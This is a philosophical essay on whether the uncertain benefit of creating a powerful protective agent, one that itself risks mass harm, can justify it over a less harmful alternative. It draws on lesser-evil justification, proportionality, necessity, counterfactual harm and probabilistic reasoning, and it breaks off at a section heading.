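# Weighing Uncertain Benefits from Powerful Agents against Less Harmful Alternatives

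## The problem and the concepts it needs

People sometimes defend an action that harms or endangers others by pointing to the good it may do. Moral philosophers have mostly studied this defence in work on self-defence, war and rescue, where the standard cases involve a few people and outcomes that everyone can foresee. The defence is harder to assess when both the good and the harm are only probable, and when a less harmful alternative would achieve most of the same good. A proposal to create or empower an agent strong enough to prevent a catastrophe has all of these features, because such an agent might also cause one.

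An example with invented figures illustrates the problem. A catastrophe that would kill 100,000 people has a 10% chance of happening if nobody acts. Planners have two options. The Protector option is to create a powerful agent, which would cut the chance of catastrophe to 1% but would have its own 1% chance of killing 100,000 people. The Milder option is to take ordinary protective measures, which would cut the chance of catastrophe only to 3% and cause an expected 100 deaths. (The expected number of deaths is the sum of each possible death toll multiplied by its probability.) Both options endanger innocent people who have not consented to the risk.

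Can the Protector option's probable benefit justify it when the Milder option exists? The Protector option looks impressive compared with doing nothing, but its extra benefit over the Milder option is much smaller, and it is more dangerous.

### Lesser evil and liability

There is a moral presumption against harming people, so anyone who does it needs a justification. Jeff McMahan, in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, lists several that depend on what the victim has done. She may deserve the harm, have consented to it, or be responsible for the fact that someone has to suffer it. Whatever she has done, harming her can also be justified because it is necessary to prevent a much greater harm to others. Philosophers call this a lesser-evil justification.

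The usual illustration is Trolley, which Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, adapted from a case by Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is heading for five workmen who cannot get away. A bystander can throw a switch and turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead. Thomson thought that the bystander may throw the switch and, more tentatively, that he wrongs the man he kills by doing so, because he offers the man's life for the other five when the man never offered it himself. So an act can be permissible and still wrong somebody, which is central to how lesser-evil justifications work. The victim keeps his right not to be killed, and the bystander permissibly infringes it.

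In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), a culpable attacker tries to kill a rival out of jealousy, and the rival can save himself only by throwing a lethal grenade. Most people think he may throw it. The explanation is that the attacker is liable to defensive harm. He is responsible for the threat, so the rival does not wrong him by inflicting a certain amount of harm in self-defense. The greater good cannot explain the permission, because killing the attacker saves one life but also takes one. Since the attacker is liable, he has no grounds to complain or claim compensation, and he may not fight back. Theorists disagree about whether he has forfeited a right he used to have or never had a right that covered this situation.

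*Justifying Harm* (David Rodin, 2011) points out that the two justifications also count harms differently. If fifty villains attack one innocent person, each of them is still liable to defensive killing, and nobody adds up the fifty deaths to see whether they outweigh the one. A villain is also no less liable if he is a surgeon on whom five other lives depend. Rodin contrasts this with a man who, while rushing to save an infant at the edge of a precipice, knocks over a bystander and bruises the bystander's ribs. In this case the harms do add up, so if the bystander were a surgeon and the bruising kept him from his work, the effect on his patients would count too.

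The planners in the example need a lesser-evil justification because they cannot appeal to liability, desert or consent. Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable. Some require blame for an unjust threat, others require only moral responsibility for it, and Thomson later held that even someone who threatens another's life through no act of her own can be liable. The people whom the protector might kill meet none of these conditions, because they threaten nobody. They have also done nothing to deserve death and have not consented to the risk.

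The planners may be among the people the catastrophe would kill. Some philosophers, including Jonathan Quong, think people may give their own lives extra weight, sometimes enough to permit harming someone who is not liable. Critics ask why this permission would not also let people trample innocent bystanders to death while escaping danger, and its defenders have had to add principles that restrict it. Even if some version of the permission is defensible, it would give extra weight only to the part of the benefit that goes to the planners or people close to them, while the Protector option is supposed to be justified by the 100,000 lives at stake.

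### How much good a lesser-evil justification requires

The workman keeps his right, so it still counts against killing him even when saving the five outweighs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a lesser-evil justification therefore requires the good to be substantially greater than the harm. McMahan reaches the same conclusion by comparing constraints. On the common view, the moral constraint against harming people is stronger than any constraint against allowing them to suffer equivalent harm, so an agent who harms an innocent person to prevent harm to others must prevent substantially more harm than she inflicts.

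Neither account specifies how much good justifies a given harm, and there is probably no single ratio. Thomson compares Trolley with a case she calls Transplant, in which a surgeon could save five dying patients by cutting up one healthy visitor for his organs. In both cases one death would save five people, yet everyone she asked thought the surgeon may not operate. How an agent brings about a harm therefore affects how much good is needed to justify it. Philosophers who accept this often use the concept of morally weighted harm, which is harm counted more or less heavily depending on who suffers it and how it comes about.

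Thomson's own explanation in 1985 was that the bystander redirects an existing threat from five people to one, without using means that themselves infringe the one person's rights. Another of Foot's cases instead involves creating a new threat. A hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. Thomson thought it plain that the hospital may not make the gas.

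On this point the Protector option looks more like the gas case than the trolley case, because the planners would be creating a new danger that could kill 100,000 people rather than redirecting an existing one towards fewer people. This is a difficulty for any defence of the option by analogy with Trolley, but not a refutation. Thomson was judging certain deaths at a ratio of five to one, and her verdicts do not settle how to weigh a 1% risk against a large reduction in a 10% risk. If the Milder option's expected deaths also come from new dangers, the same objection applies to it on a smaller scale.

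*Thomson's Trolley Problem* reports that Thomson later came to think she had been wrong to reject Foot's solution, on which killing one person is worse than letting five die. In 1985 she had noted that, under this principle, the bystander may not throw the switch. If Foot's solution is right, the planners are permitted to do even less than the original Trolley case suggests.

It also matters who gets the benefit. McMahan observes that harming a person can be justified when it spares her an only slightly greater harm, but when it spares someone else, the harm prevented must be much greater. Suppose the protector would endanger the same 100,000 people whom the catastrophe threatens. The planners could then tell each of them that she is safer with the protector than without it. They could not say this if the protector instead endangered people in a distant country whom the catastrophe would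 never have reached. The figures in the example fit either case.

### Proportionality, necessity and beneficence

Proportionality requires that the good an action achieves be large enough to justify the harm it does, compared with doing nothing. A woman who can stop an angry acquaintance from slapping her only by killing him with a flamethrower has to put up with the slap. Philosophers distinguish narrow proportionality, which limits how much harm an agent may do to someone who is liable to be harmed, from wide proportionality, which covers harm to people who are not. Wide proportionality applies to the protector's potential victims, and McMahan holds that a widely disproportionate act is always impermissible, because an agent appeals to the lesser evil only when no other justification is available. The comparison with "doing nothing" is not fully clear, because it needs a counterfactual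 baseline, the course of events with which an action's results are compared, and philosophers have proposed several.

Necessity depends on the agent's other options. Roughly, it forbids her to cause more harm than she needs to in order to achieve her aim. In McMahan's example, an unjust combatant is about to launch a weapon that will kill 1,000 people on the just side. The just side can stop him with either of two weapons, both certain to work. One causes an injury he will soon recover from, and the other leaves him in chronic pain for life. Inflicting lifelong pain on one unjust attacker to save 1,000 people is not disproportionate, but it is still wrong here because the first weapon would also have stopped him.

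McMahan's case is easy because both weapons work equally well. The Milder option is less harmful than the Protector option but also less effective, so a rule requiring the least harmful means of achieving the planners' aim gives no clear answer. Necessity has to mean that no less harmful alternative is good enough to make the extra harm unjustified. This allows a trade-off between harm and effectiveness, which Seth Lazar has analysed in detail. The agent must also be able to use the alternative, and probably must have evidence of it, as the planners do of the Milder option. A hidden trapdoor through which a victim might have escaped does not make his self-defence unnecessary if he had no way of knowing about it.

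Beneficence is the moral reason, and sometimes the duty, to help others or prevent harm to them. Without it the planners would have little reason to act, since most of the people at risk are strangers. But most non-consequentialists think that, other things equal, it is weaker than the duty not to harm. Thomson reports Foot's view that people are bound more strictly not to injure others than to help them.

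Philosophers disagree about whether beneficence can require someone to do harm that is justified as the lesser evil. Most who have considered the question regard turning the trolley as optional. Helen Frowe argues that it is a duty, because a bystander who can save five at no risk to himself and without imposing disproportionate harm on anyone seems to meet the ordinary conditions for a duty of rescue. If she is right, the planners would not be free to decline a justified Protector option. But beneficence also supports the Milder option, which removes most of the risk of catastrophe, so the duty of rescue does not by itself show that the planners should choose the Protector option.

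### What the planners can know

All the figures in the example describe chances. The catastrophe either is or is not coming, and the protector, once built, either will or will not turn on people. Derek Parfit distinguished senses of "wrong" for situations like this. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains them with the case of someone who takes candy from a baby for fun and, because the candy contains a deadly poison he doesn't know about, saves the child's life. His act is not wrong in the fact-relative sense, which depends on all the morally relevant facts. If he had no sign of the poison, it is wrong in the evidence-relative sense, which depends on what the available evidence gives him decisive reason to believe.

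Fact-relative and evidence-relative permissibility can also differ for the planners. Suppose they create the protector, it behaves perfectly, and it stops a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Relative to the facts, they may have done nothing wrong. But their evidence at the time was that the protector had a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people and that a milder option was available, and the good outcome does not change what that evidence supported. Conversely, a choice that the evidence fully supported can end in disaster. Since the planners have to choose before they know the outcome, they can use only the evidence-relative standard, though philosophers disagree about how a mere probability of success should count.

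### Three moral starting points

A consequentialist judges actions by their outcomes and does not think doing harm is inherently harder to justify than allowing it. McMahan notes that certain forms of consequentialism permit harming one person to prevent only slightly greater harm to others. For a consequentialist who thinks people must do whatever has the best expected outcome, proportionality and necessity merge into a single ranking of doing nothing, the Protector option and the Milder option. The Protector option is then permissible only if it ranks first, not merely above doing nothing. Because the ranking depends on the figures, a consequentialist should worry a good deal about whether the protector's chance of disaster is really 1%.

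A rights theorist who allows exceptions agrees with Thomson that "rights trump utilities", at least in the sense that a better total does not by itself justify infringing a right. She would first ask whether the Protector option prevents so much more harm than it threatens that it overrides the rights of the people it endangers, giving extra weight to the fact that the planners themselves would create the danger. If so, she would ask whether its advantage over the Milder option is large enough to justify the additional danger. The Protector option could easily pass the first test and still fail the second. Even if the planners acted permissibly, she would probably think that the families of anyone the protector killed had a claim to compensation.

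An absolutist about rights denies that any amount of good can justify infringing a person's right not to be killed. If the Protector option were certain to kill even one innocent person, she would reject it, even if that meant leaving the 10% chance of catastrophe in place. Her position is harder to state when an option only risks killing someone. If every such risk infringes a person's right, the Milder option is also forbidden, and so is careful driving, since even a careful driver can lose control and kill a pedestrian. If only risks above some level infringe the right, she has to say what that level is and whether it applies to each person's risk or to the total. She might instead prohibit only intentional killing. But the planners do not intend the protector to kill anyone, so this would not rule out either option, and she would need another principle to choose between them.

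## What the benefit is measured against

Anyone who thinks the Protector option's benefit could help justify it has to say how large the benefit is, and that takes a comparison. Comparing how people fare after an action with how they fared before it doesn't work. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, discusses a terminally ill patient whose illness causes him more and more suffering. The best treatment also causes suffering, but less than the illness would have caused. The patient is worse off after the treatment than before it, but the doctor has clearly benefited him, because he would have fared worse without the treatment.

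### The counterfactual comparative account

Under the most widely accepted definition of harm and benefit, the counterfactual comparative account, an act benefits a person by as much as it leaves her better off than she would otherwise have been, and harms her by as much as it leaves her worse off. So a protector could benefit people even if the world grew more dangerous after its creation, as long as the world would have grown even more dangerous without it.

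Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a formula. They start with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment 80% of patients survive, but only Treatment 2 kills people who would have lived without it. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour Treatment 1.

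To capture the difference, they choose a default action (here, no treatment) and compare each patient's actual outcome with the outcome she would have had under the default. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one patient, so the comparison needs a causal model, which supplies the probability of each default outcome given what actually happened. The harm is then

harm = Σ P(y\* | what happened) × max{0, U(y\*) − U(y)}

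where y is the actual outcome, y\* is a possible outcome under the default, and U measures how well off the person is. The "max" stops the cases in which the default would have been worse from cancelling out the cases in which it would have been better. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Before anyone acts, the expected benefit minus the expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default.

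If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, Treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm, while Treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. Both have a net gain of 0.3, so someone who only maximises expected utility has no preference between them. Someone who gives harm any extra weight prefers Treatment 1. Richens and colleagues call this extra weight λ, and an agent with that weight accepts one more unit of harm only if it brings at least 1 + λ more units of benefit. This is a simple version of morally weighted harm, and it is too simple for some purposes because a single number can't distinguish redirecting an existing threat from creating a new one.

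### Preemption

The basic formula can miss harm to people who would have suffered the same fate anyway. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that could save a camp of refugees by bombing a nearby rebel group that is about to kill them. The drone bombs the refugee camp instead and kills the refugees. They would have died if the drone had done nothing, so on the counterfactual comparative account the bombing did not harm them. Philosophers call this the preemption problem, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect.

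The problem affects the planners' figures if the protector endangers the same people as the catastrophe. The protector's 1% chance of killing 100,000 people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. But the catastrophe had a 10% chance of killing those people anyway, so if the two risks are independent, only 900 of the 1,000 deaths count as harm on this account. If the catastrophe were 99% likely, only 10 would count. It is hard to believe that a protector that turned on people would do them less harm the more danger they were already in. If a desperate situation makes the risk easier to justify, that is because people have more to gain from protection.

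Beckers and colleagues offer a causal account of harm instead. An event harms someone if she ends up below some default level of well-being and the event, rather than an alternative to it, caused her to end up there rather than somewhere better. They use a definition of causation from Halpern, which allows some facts to be held fixed at their actual values when considering what would have happened without the event. They illustrate it with Ben Bradley's case in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, he would still have died. But the cannonball did not in fact kill him, since he was already dead. If that fact is held fixed, Batman would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. Similarly, the rebels did not in fact kill the refugees, so the bombing harmed them.

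Richens and colleagues handle preemption by leaving some causal routes out of the comparison. In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. If we ignore the effect of Alice's theft on Eve's behaviour, Bob would have kept his clubs had Alice not taken them, so Alice harmed him. But it is hard to know when to ignore such effects. In one case, Alice steals one dollar from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing two. In another, Alice shoots a captive, killing him painlessly, because that is the only way to stop Eve from torturing him to death. The two cases have the same causal structure, but many people think Alice harmed Bob and did not harm the captive. Richens and colleagues conclude that "did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer, because it can refer to direct harm or overall harm. Beckers and colleagues object that someone who is free to choose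 the causal routes can tailor the result.

Their own account faces a counterexample. A soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter would have fired if the officer had tried, and a second fires because the officer doesn't try. The soldier would have died whatever the officer did. But the first sharpshooter did not fire, and if we hold that fixed, a rescue would have succeeded. So on Richens and colleagues' reading of the causal account, the officer harmed the soldier.

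Neither formula gives the intuitive answer in every case. But both groups can say that a protector that killed people would harm them even if a catastrophe was coming, which is what matters for a lesser-evil justification. The planners should count all 1,000 expected deaths as harm. They can still argue that the harm is justified, and the causal account allows this. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that injures its passenger by steering into a safety fence to avoid a much worse collision. They count the injury as harm but think the manufacturer could still defend the policy that led to it.

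### Choosing the baseline

Both accounts need a default, and neither provides a way to find it. If Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, she has merely failed to benefit him. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, she harms him by keeping them. She does the same thing physically in both cases, but she owes him the clubs only in the second. So the choice of a default can involve a moral judgement, and people who disagree about an action may be disagreeing about the default.

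Even "doing nothing" is a contestable default. *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (Norcross, 2025) defends a case in which an agent sits in front of a hundred buttons. If she presses none of them, a victim will suffer excruciating agony. Button 99 makes the agony very slightly milder, and each lower button makes it slightly milder still, down to button 0, which spares him altogether. She presses 99. Compared with doing nothing, she has benefited the victim, which Norcross finds absurd. Eggleston accepts that verdict. He says that only a monster would choose 99 but that doing so is still a benefit, just as slightly reducing a pleasure someone was about to enjoy would harm him, even if the agent could have taken it all away.

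Norcross replies that in that case the verdict has no moral importance. Once all the options are known, learning that button 99 was better than no button adds nothing. This seems right whichever side is correct about the meaning of "benefit", and it applies to the planners. The Protector option does much better than doing nothing, but planners who could choose the Milder option instead cannot defend the Protector option on that ground alone.

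The choice of baseline also changes the size of the benefit. With no protection, the catastrophe would cause 10,000 expected deaths, of which the protector averts 9,000. If another authority will adopt the Milder option whatever the planners do, the chance of catastrophe is already down to 3%, or 3,000 expected deaths. If the protector removes 90% of that remaining risk, as it does when it works alone, it averts 2,700 expected deaths.

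| What happens without the protector | Expected deaths from the catastrophe | Deaths the protector averts | Deaths the protector causes | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Milder option in place | 3,000 | 2,700 | 1,000 | 1,700 |

The protector is as dangerous as before, but the ratio of good to harm has dropped from 9 to 2.7. Someone who thinks an agent must prevent at least five deaths for each one it causes would allow the protector in the first situation and forbid it in the second.

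The 90% figure assumes that the protector is as good at stopping the catastrophes that ordinary measures miss as it is at stopping the rest. If ordinary measures also miss every catastrophe that the protector misses, a 1% chance of catastrophe remains and the protector averts only 2,000 deaths. If the two never miss the same catastrophe, it averts all 3,000. The planners would need to know which of these three cases is closest to the truth, and they cannot work that out from how well each option performs alone.

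Which row of the table applies depends on who controls the Milder option. The benefit is 2,700 if somebody else will provide that option and 9,000 if nobody can or will. If the planners themselves decide whether to provide it, they should not be able to raise their protector's benefit from 2,700 to 9,000 just by refusing. They have to compare the two options directly, and that comparison falls under necessity.

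### "Someone else would do it anyway"

Suppose a second group will create an identical protector if the planners don't. Then the planners' protector neither prevents nor adds any deaths compared with what would happen otherwise. People use this argument from replaceability both to deny someone credit for a good and to excuse a harm.

A benefit counts for less in an agent's favor if someone else would have provided it anyway, because the reason to help people depends on what will happen to them without the help. A swimmer has little reason to dive in after a child whom a lifeguard has already reached. An apparent benefit can even be a loss if the agent displaces someone who would have done better. Norcross adds to his button case a bystander, Back-Up, who would have pressed button 0 but wanders off when he sees that the agent is at the controls. The victim suffers slightly less than if the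 agent had sat still, but he would not have suffered at all if she had never come. Planners whose project takes money or authority away from a more careful agency may be in the same position.

The excuse that someone else would have done the same harm is weaker. Bob has a complaint against Alice for stealing his clubs, even if Eve was waiting to steal them. *Loss Counterfactuals* defends the legal practice of leaving other wrongs out of the comparison when measuring a claimant's loss. If a defendant could plead that another wrong would have caused the same loss, the two wrongs together would leave the victim without a remedy, and the defendant would benefit from wrongdoing.

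Sometimes the "someone else" is the agent himself. In another of Norcross's cases, a violent basketball coach chokes a woman who has irritated him. If he had not choked her, he would have assaulted her even more violently, and he holds back only because he has been taking anger-management classes. If the baseline is what he would most probably have done instead, he has benefited her. Eggleston and Norcross agree that this is preposterous, and Eggleston notes that such a baseline favours malevolent people, since their next most likely act tends to be worse. Planners who say that they would otherwise have built something more dangerous are relying on the same baseline.

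A rights theorist can explain why planners must deduct the benefits that a second group would have produced anyway, but cannot excuse the deaths they cause on the grounds that the second group would have caused them anyway. A right not to be killed is a claim against each person separately, and one person's readiness to violate it does not release anyone else from the duty to respect it. A consequentialist will reject this explanation because she sees no reason to care who acts if the same number of people will die either way. But she must treat benefits the same way. If planners subtract the deaths that the second group would have caused, they must also subtract the deaths that it would have averted, which leaves them no benefit to justify acting.

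A better argument for the planners is that their protector would be safer. Suppose the second group's protector would be equally effective but would have a 3% chance of killing 100,000 people, compared with 1% for the planners' own. By building first, the planners would avert 2,000 expected deaths. This argument could be right, but only if the second group would otherwise go ahead and will stop once the planners have succeeded. If it doesn't stop, the planners have added their protector's risk to that of the second group's. If each group is building only because it expects the other to build, each can truthfully say that holding back alone would not prevent a protector from being built, although an agreement between them would.

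### When the people harmed are also the people protected

If the protector endangers the same 100,000 people as the catastrophe, each person's risk of death falls from 10% to about 2%, with about 1% from the catastrophe and 1% from the protector. This gives each of them a reason to accept the protector in advance. The protector would kill either everyone in the group or no one, so the planners would not be knowingly sacrificing some members for the rest.

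However, someone can have a reason to consent without having consented, and good odds do not make up for the harm to a person who loses. A surgeon who leaves a scar while removing a tumour has left her patient better off. If the patient dies during the operation, the surgeon has not made him better off, even if the operation was a sensible risk.

Eggert (2024) argues in *Compensating beneficiaries* that even people who benefit overall can have a claim to compensation. Her main example is military rescue, in which soldiers may permissibly injure civilians as a side effect of saving them. Some of those civilians might have become victims of atrocities without the intervention, so by the usual counterfactual comparison they gained overall. Eggert thinks this can be the wrong comparison for compensation, and that the right one is sometimes with what agents ought to have done rather than with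 what would have happened. Her view is attractive because it is odd to decide what a person is due by comparing their situation with a massacre.

The same reasoning could apply to the protector. Suppose a government owed its people ordinary protective measures but never provided them. A woman the protector injures could then compare her condition with the life she would have had under those measures. The planners could not dismiss her claim by pointing out that she might otherwise have died in the catastrophe.

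This baseline is wrong for some purposes. If the government will neglect its duty whatever the planners do, the people are unprotected, and a protector would avert 9,000 expected deaths. Planners who assumed that everyone else would behave well would underestimate the danger. Planners should therefore base their decision on what others will do, though what others ought to do may still determine what the victims can claim afterwards.

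Philosophers also disagree about who should pay compensation. Eggert holds that the duty need not fall on whoever caused the harm. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Compensation & Proportionality in War*, places it on those who authorise or commit the infringement and also benefit from it, even if the unjust aggressor cannot or will not pay. *Permissible Rights Infringements, Benefits, and Compensation* (2021) assigns the beneficiaries a special duty to alleviate the victim's harm. If the planners belong to the population they protect, they would have to pay under both of the last two views. If they are outsiders who gain nothing, the special duty would fall on the people they saved. These views do little to justify the Protector option in advance, because the main harm it threatens is death, for which the victims cannot be compensated.

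### Alternatives in research ethics and public health

Researchers who experiment on animals also impose harm for the sake of an uncertain good. *Principles of Animal Research Ethics* (2020), by David DeGrazia and Tom Beauchamp, sets three conditions on the good that such research is meant to produce. First, using animals must be the only ethically acceptable way to address the research problem. Second, the prospect of benefit to society must outweigh the expected costs and risks to human beings. Third, this net benefit must be valuable enough to justify the harm to the animals.

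Under the first condition, the case for doing good depends partly on the alternatives. If a cell culture would answer the question equally well, the value of the answer, however great, cannot justify the experiment on animals. The condition is harder to apply to the Milder option, because whether that option counts as an alternative method depends on how the planners describe their problem. It might solve the problem of bringing the risk down to a tolerable level, but it does not solve the problem of making the catastrophe as unlikely as possible. Planners who prefer the protector could pass the test simply by choosing the more demanding description, so they would need an independent reason for it.

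James Childress and colleagues, in *Public Health Ethics* (2002), proposed five conditions for public health measures that infringe moral considerations such as liberty or privacy. The measure must be likely to work, and its benefits must be proportionate to what it infringes. It must be necessary, it must infringe those considerations as little as possible, and officials must be able to justify it publicly to the people it affects. Their example of necessity is tuberculosis treatment. Other things being equal, a policy that offers patients incentives to complete their treatment takes priority over one that detains them until they are cured, and anyone who favours detention must show that it is needed.

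That burden of proof would matter in practice because nobody knows exactly how well either option would work. The planners would have to give the people at risk good reasons to think that ordinary measures are not enough, and a large benefit compared with no protection would not be such a reason. The five conditions include no rule for how much effectiveness a community should give up for a safer measure.

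## How the probability of success counts

The 9,000 deaths the protector is expected to avert are an average. If the planners create it, there is a 9% chance that it saves 100,000 people and a 91% chance that it saves nobody, usually because no catastrophe was coming. So the planners need to justify counting such an unlikely benefit as a reason to endanger people, and they need a rule for how much weight to give it.

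### Discounting the good by its probability

The simplest rule multiplies each good and each harm by its probability and compares the totals. Risk analysts already assess dangers this way. Sven Ove Hansson explains in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that the standard method is to multiply the probability of an unwanted event by a measure of its severity. Under this rule, a 9% chance of saving 100,000 people counts the same as saving 9,000 for certain.

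The people at risk have some reason to accept this rule. The protector improves each person's chance of survival by nine percentage points. So would a measure that was certain to save 9,000 of the 100,000, if nobody could tell which 9,000. Someone who cares only about her own survival therefore has no reason to prefer either. The rule also does not justify pointless harm, because an action that cannot succeed has an expected benefit of zero.

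Someone who discounts by probability can still give some deaths more weight than others. Underwood (2019), in *Moral Reasoning and Action in War*, recommends that soldiers maximise the expectation that the harm from a threat will fall on the people most responsible for it. The planners can't use his weights, since everyone they endanger is equally innocent, but they can still require an option to avert five deaths for each one it causes. The Protector option meets this requirement when nobody else provides protection.

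That result is sensitive to the estimated chance of catastrophe. If the chance is really 2% and the protector would still remove nine tenths of it, the protector averts only 1,800 expected deaths, well short of the 5,000 it would need. Planners who discount by probability therefore rely heavily on their estimates, and if several groups can each act alone, the group with the most optimistic estimate is the most likely to go ahead.

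### A minimum chance of success

Some people think a low probability of success can make a harmful act impermissible, as well as reducing its expected benefit. In traditional just war theory, a state may not go to war without a reasonable chance of success, however just its cause. A general success condition would permit a harmful act only if the act had at least some minimum chance of achieving its aim. Its rationale is that a bystander killed in a hopeless attempt dies for nothing, and that whoever killed her could have foreseen this.

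Requiring a decent chance of success gives a strange result when a victim can't save himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case called Western, adapted from Daniel Statman. A gang that wants to kill Wayne has surrounded his shelter, and nobody is coming to help. He could shoot one or two of them with his last bullets, but the others would almost certainly still kill him. Under this requirement, Wayne must apparently let them kill him without a fight. The necessity condition seems to imply the same, because shooting them can't be necessary to save his life if it won't save him. Statman thinks this result comes close to refuting any theory that implies it.

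Most replies identify a goal other than survival that Wayne can achieve. Statman's own reply is that Wayne can defend his honour even though he cannot defend his life. Edmund Flanigan thinks futile resistance is better justified as a fitting protest against the wrong. Others appeal to punishing the aggressors or giving them what they deserve. On any of these views, Wayne can satisfy the success condition because he has an excellent chance of standing up for himself, despite his tiny chance of surviving.

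The planners can't make much use of this. Their only aim is to prevent the catastrophe, so a protector that fails to prevent it achieves nothing they wanted. If the catastrophe is a natural pandemic, nobody has insulted them, so they have no one to protest against. If a hostile group is behind it, the protector's victims would still be innocent, whereas Wayne shoots at people who are trying to murder him. It is hard to see how anyone could vindicate their moral status by killing people who never challenged it, and justifying those deaths would require a much greater good than a gesture of defiance.

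If there is a success condition, the planners have to meet it by preventing the catastrophe. Whether they meet it depends on how they describe success. The protector has a 90% chance of stopping a catastrophe if one is coming, but only a 9% chance of ever saving anyone. A minimum of 50% would permit the protector under the first description and forbid it under the second. A state already under attack doesn't face this ambiguity, because it knows the threat is real.

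The 9% figure seems more relevant, because the people the protector endangers face that danger whether or not a catastrophe is coming. But a minimum of 50% would then also rule out many sensible precautions. For example, a port that quarantines ships during a distant epidemic may impose small harms on sailors even though the disease would probably never have arrived.

A fixed minimum probability also doesn't vary with what is at stake. With a minimum of 10%, an agent could bruise a bystander for an 11% chance of saving ten people but not for a 9% chance of saving 100,000. Defenders of the condition could lower the minimum as the stakes rise, but if they lower it in exact proportion, they are discounting benefits by their probability again.

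### Acts that pass separately and fail together

Thresholds are also a popular way to limit the chance of wronging someone. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) observe in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that abstract discussions of military law tend to treat certainty this way, requiring an attacker to be "certain enough" that a target is a military objective. Absolutists about rights particularly need such a limit because they can hardly prohibit every risk of killing.

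*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) raises a problem for this approach. In its example, a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a rescuer can stop him only by shooting him. She thinks it is permissible to shoot him if he is doing it on purpose but not if he is innocent, and she can't be sure which it is. Suppose she allows herself to shoot when the chance that he is innocent is below 5%.

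Suppose two skiers on different slopes each threaten ten people, and each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Her rule permits each shot on its own. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so it forbids her to shoot both. This is odd, because shooting one skier doesn't weaken the case for shooting the other. Her permission seems to depend on whether she thinks of the two shots as one action.

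Requiring a minimum chance of success has the opposite problem, because acts that each fall short of the minimum can meet it together. Suppose each of twenty independent precautions has a 10% chance of stopping an attack. Each falls short of a 50% minimum, but together they have an 88% chance of stopping the attack.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply to Jackson and Smith that moral constraints protect individual persons. Each skier has a claim that the rescuer not shoot him unless the evidence against him is strong enough. Since it is strong enough in each case, she respects both claims even if she shoots both skiers. "At least one of the skiers" is not a further person with a claim of his own. So she may shoot both, and the limit applies to each skier's chance of innocence rather than to the chance that at least one of them is innocent.

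This seems right about the skiers, but it helps less when several actions endanger the same people. Suppose a community creates ten protectors over the years, each with an independent 1% chance of killing the same 100,000 people. Each protector is within a limit of 2% per person, yet each person's total risk is close to 10%, as high as the risk of the original catastrophe. A defender of thresholds has to apply the limit to the whole series, but then the planners can't tell whether they may create one protector unless they know how many others will follow.

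### Checking each possible outcome

Philosophers who write about proportionality often assume that defenders know exactly what threat they face. When defenders don't know, the natural approach is to compare expected harm with expected good. Patrick Tomlin argued in 2019 that this simple comparison is flawed and began to develop a more sophisticated account, which he called subjective proportionality. He returns to the problem in *Violence in Proportion* (2025).

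Averaging over possible threats can make a response seem proportionate when it fits none of them. In an invented case, a stranger hurries towards a woman at night. There is a 1% chance that he is going to kill her and a 99% chance that he is running for a bus. The risk of death might make the average threat serious enough for breaking his arm to be proportionate. But if he is running for a bus, he isn't liable to any harm, and if he is a murderer, she could justifiably do far worse to him.

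An alternative is to ask, for each possible outcome, whether the harm would be proportionate to the good, and then to combine the answers. Comparing the Protector option with a "Sacrifice plan" shows the difference this makes. The Sacrifice plan would certainly kill 1,000 people and would have a 9% chance of saving 100,000. The comparison assumes that the protector endangers people whom the catastrophe would not have reached, and that its behaviour does not depend on whether a catastrophe is coming.

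| | Protector option | Sacrifice plan |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths averted | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Expected deaths caused | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of killing people without saving enough others to justify it | 1% | 91% |
| Deaths caused if that happens | 100,000 | 1,000 |

Expected deaths alone don't distinguish the Sacrifice plan from the Protector option, but their possible outcomes are very different. The Sacrifice plan will probably kill people for nothing, while the Protector option will probably kill nobody, but if it does kill, it will kill an enormous number of people.

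The planners should consider both how likely a disproportionate result is and how bad it would be. If they looked only at the likelihood, which is 1% for the protector and 91% for the Sacrifice plan, they would be just as willing to create a protector with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, which can't be right. Refusing any action that might turn out disproportionate would rule out even driving. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives 1,000 for the protector and 910 for the Sacrifice plan, so in this example the planners end up close to where they started.

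Even so, when the Sacrifice plan works, it saves a hundred people for each one it kills, whereas the protector never saves more people than it kills in any outcome in which it kills. There is a 0.09% chance that it both stops a catastrophe and turns on people, in which case it kills as many as it saves. There is a 0.91% chance that it kills 100,000 people and saves no one. So the planners could never tell the protector's victims that far more people were alive because of what had happened to them. They could say only that it had been a good gamble. That may be enough to make the choice permissible relative to the evidence, but it is a different justification from the one in Trolley, where the bystander can point to five people who are alive as a result.

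### Whether rights can be multiplied by probabilities

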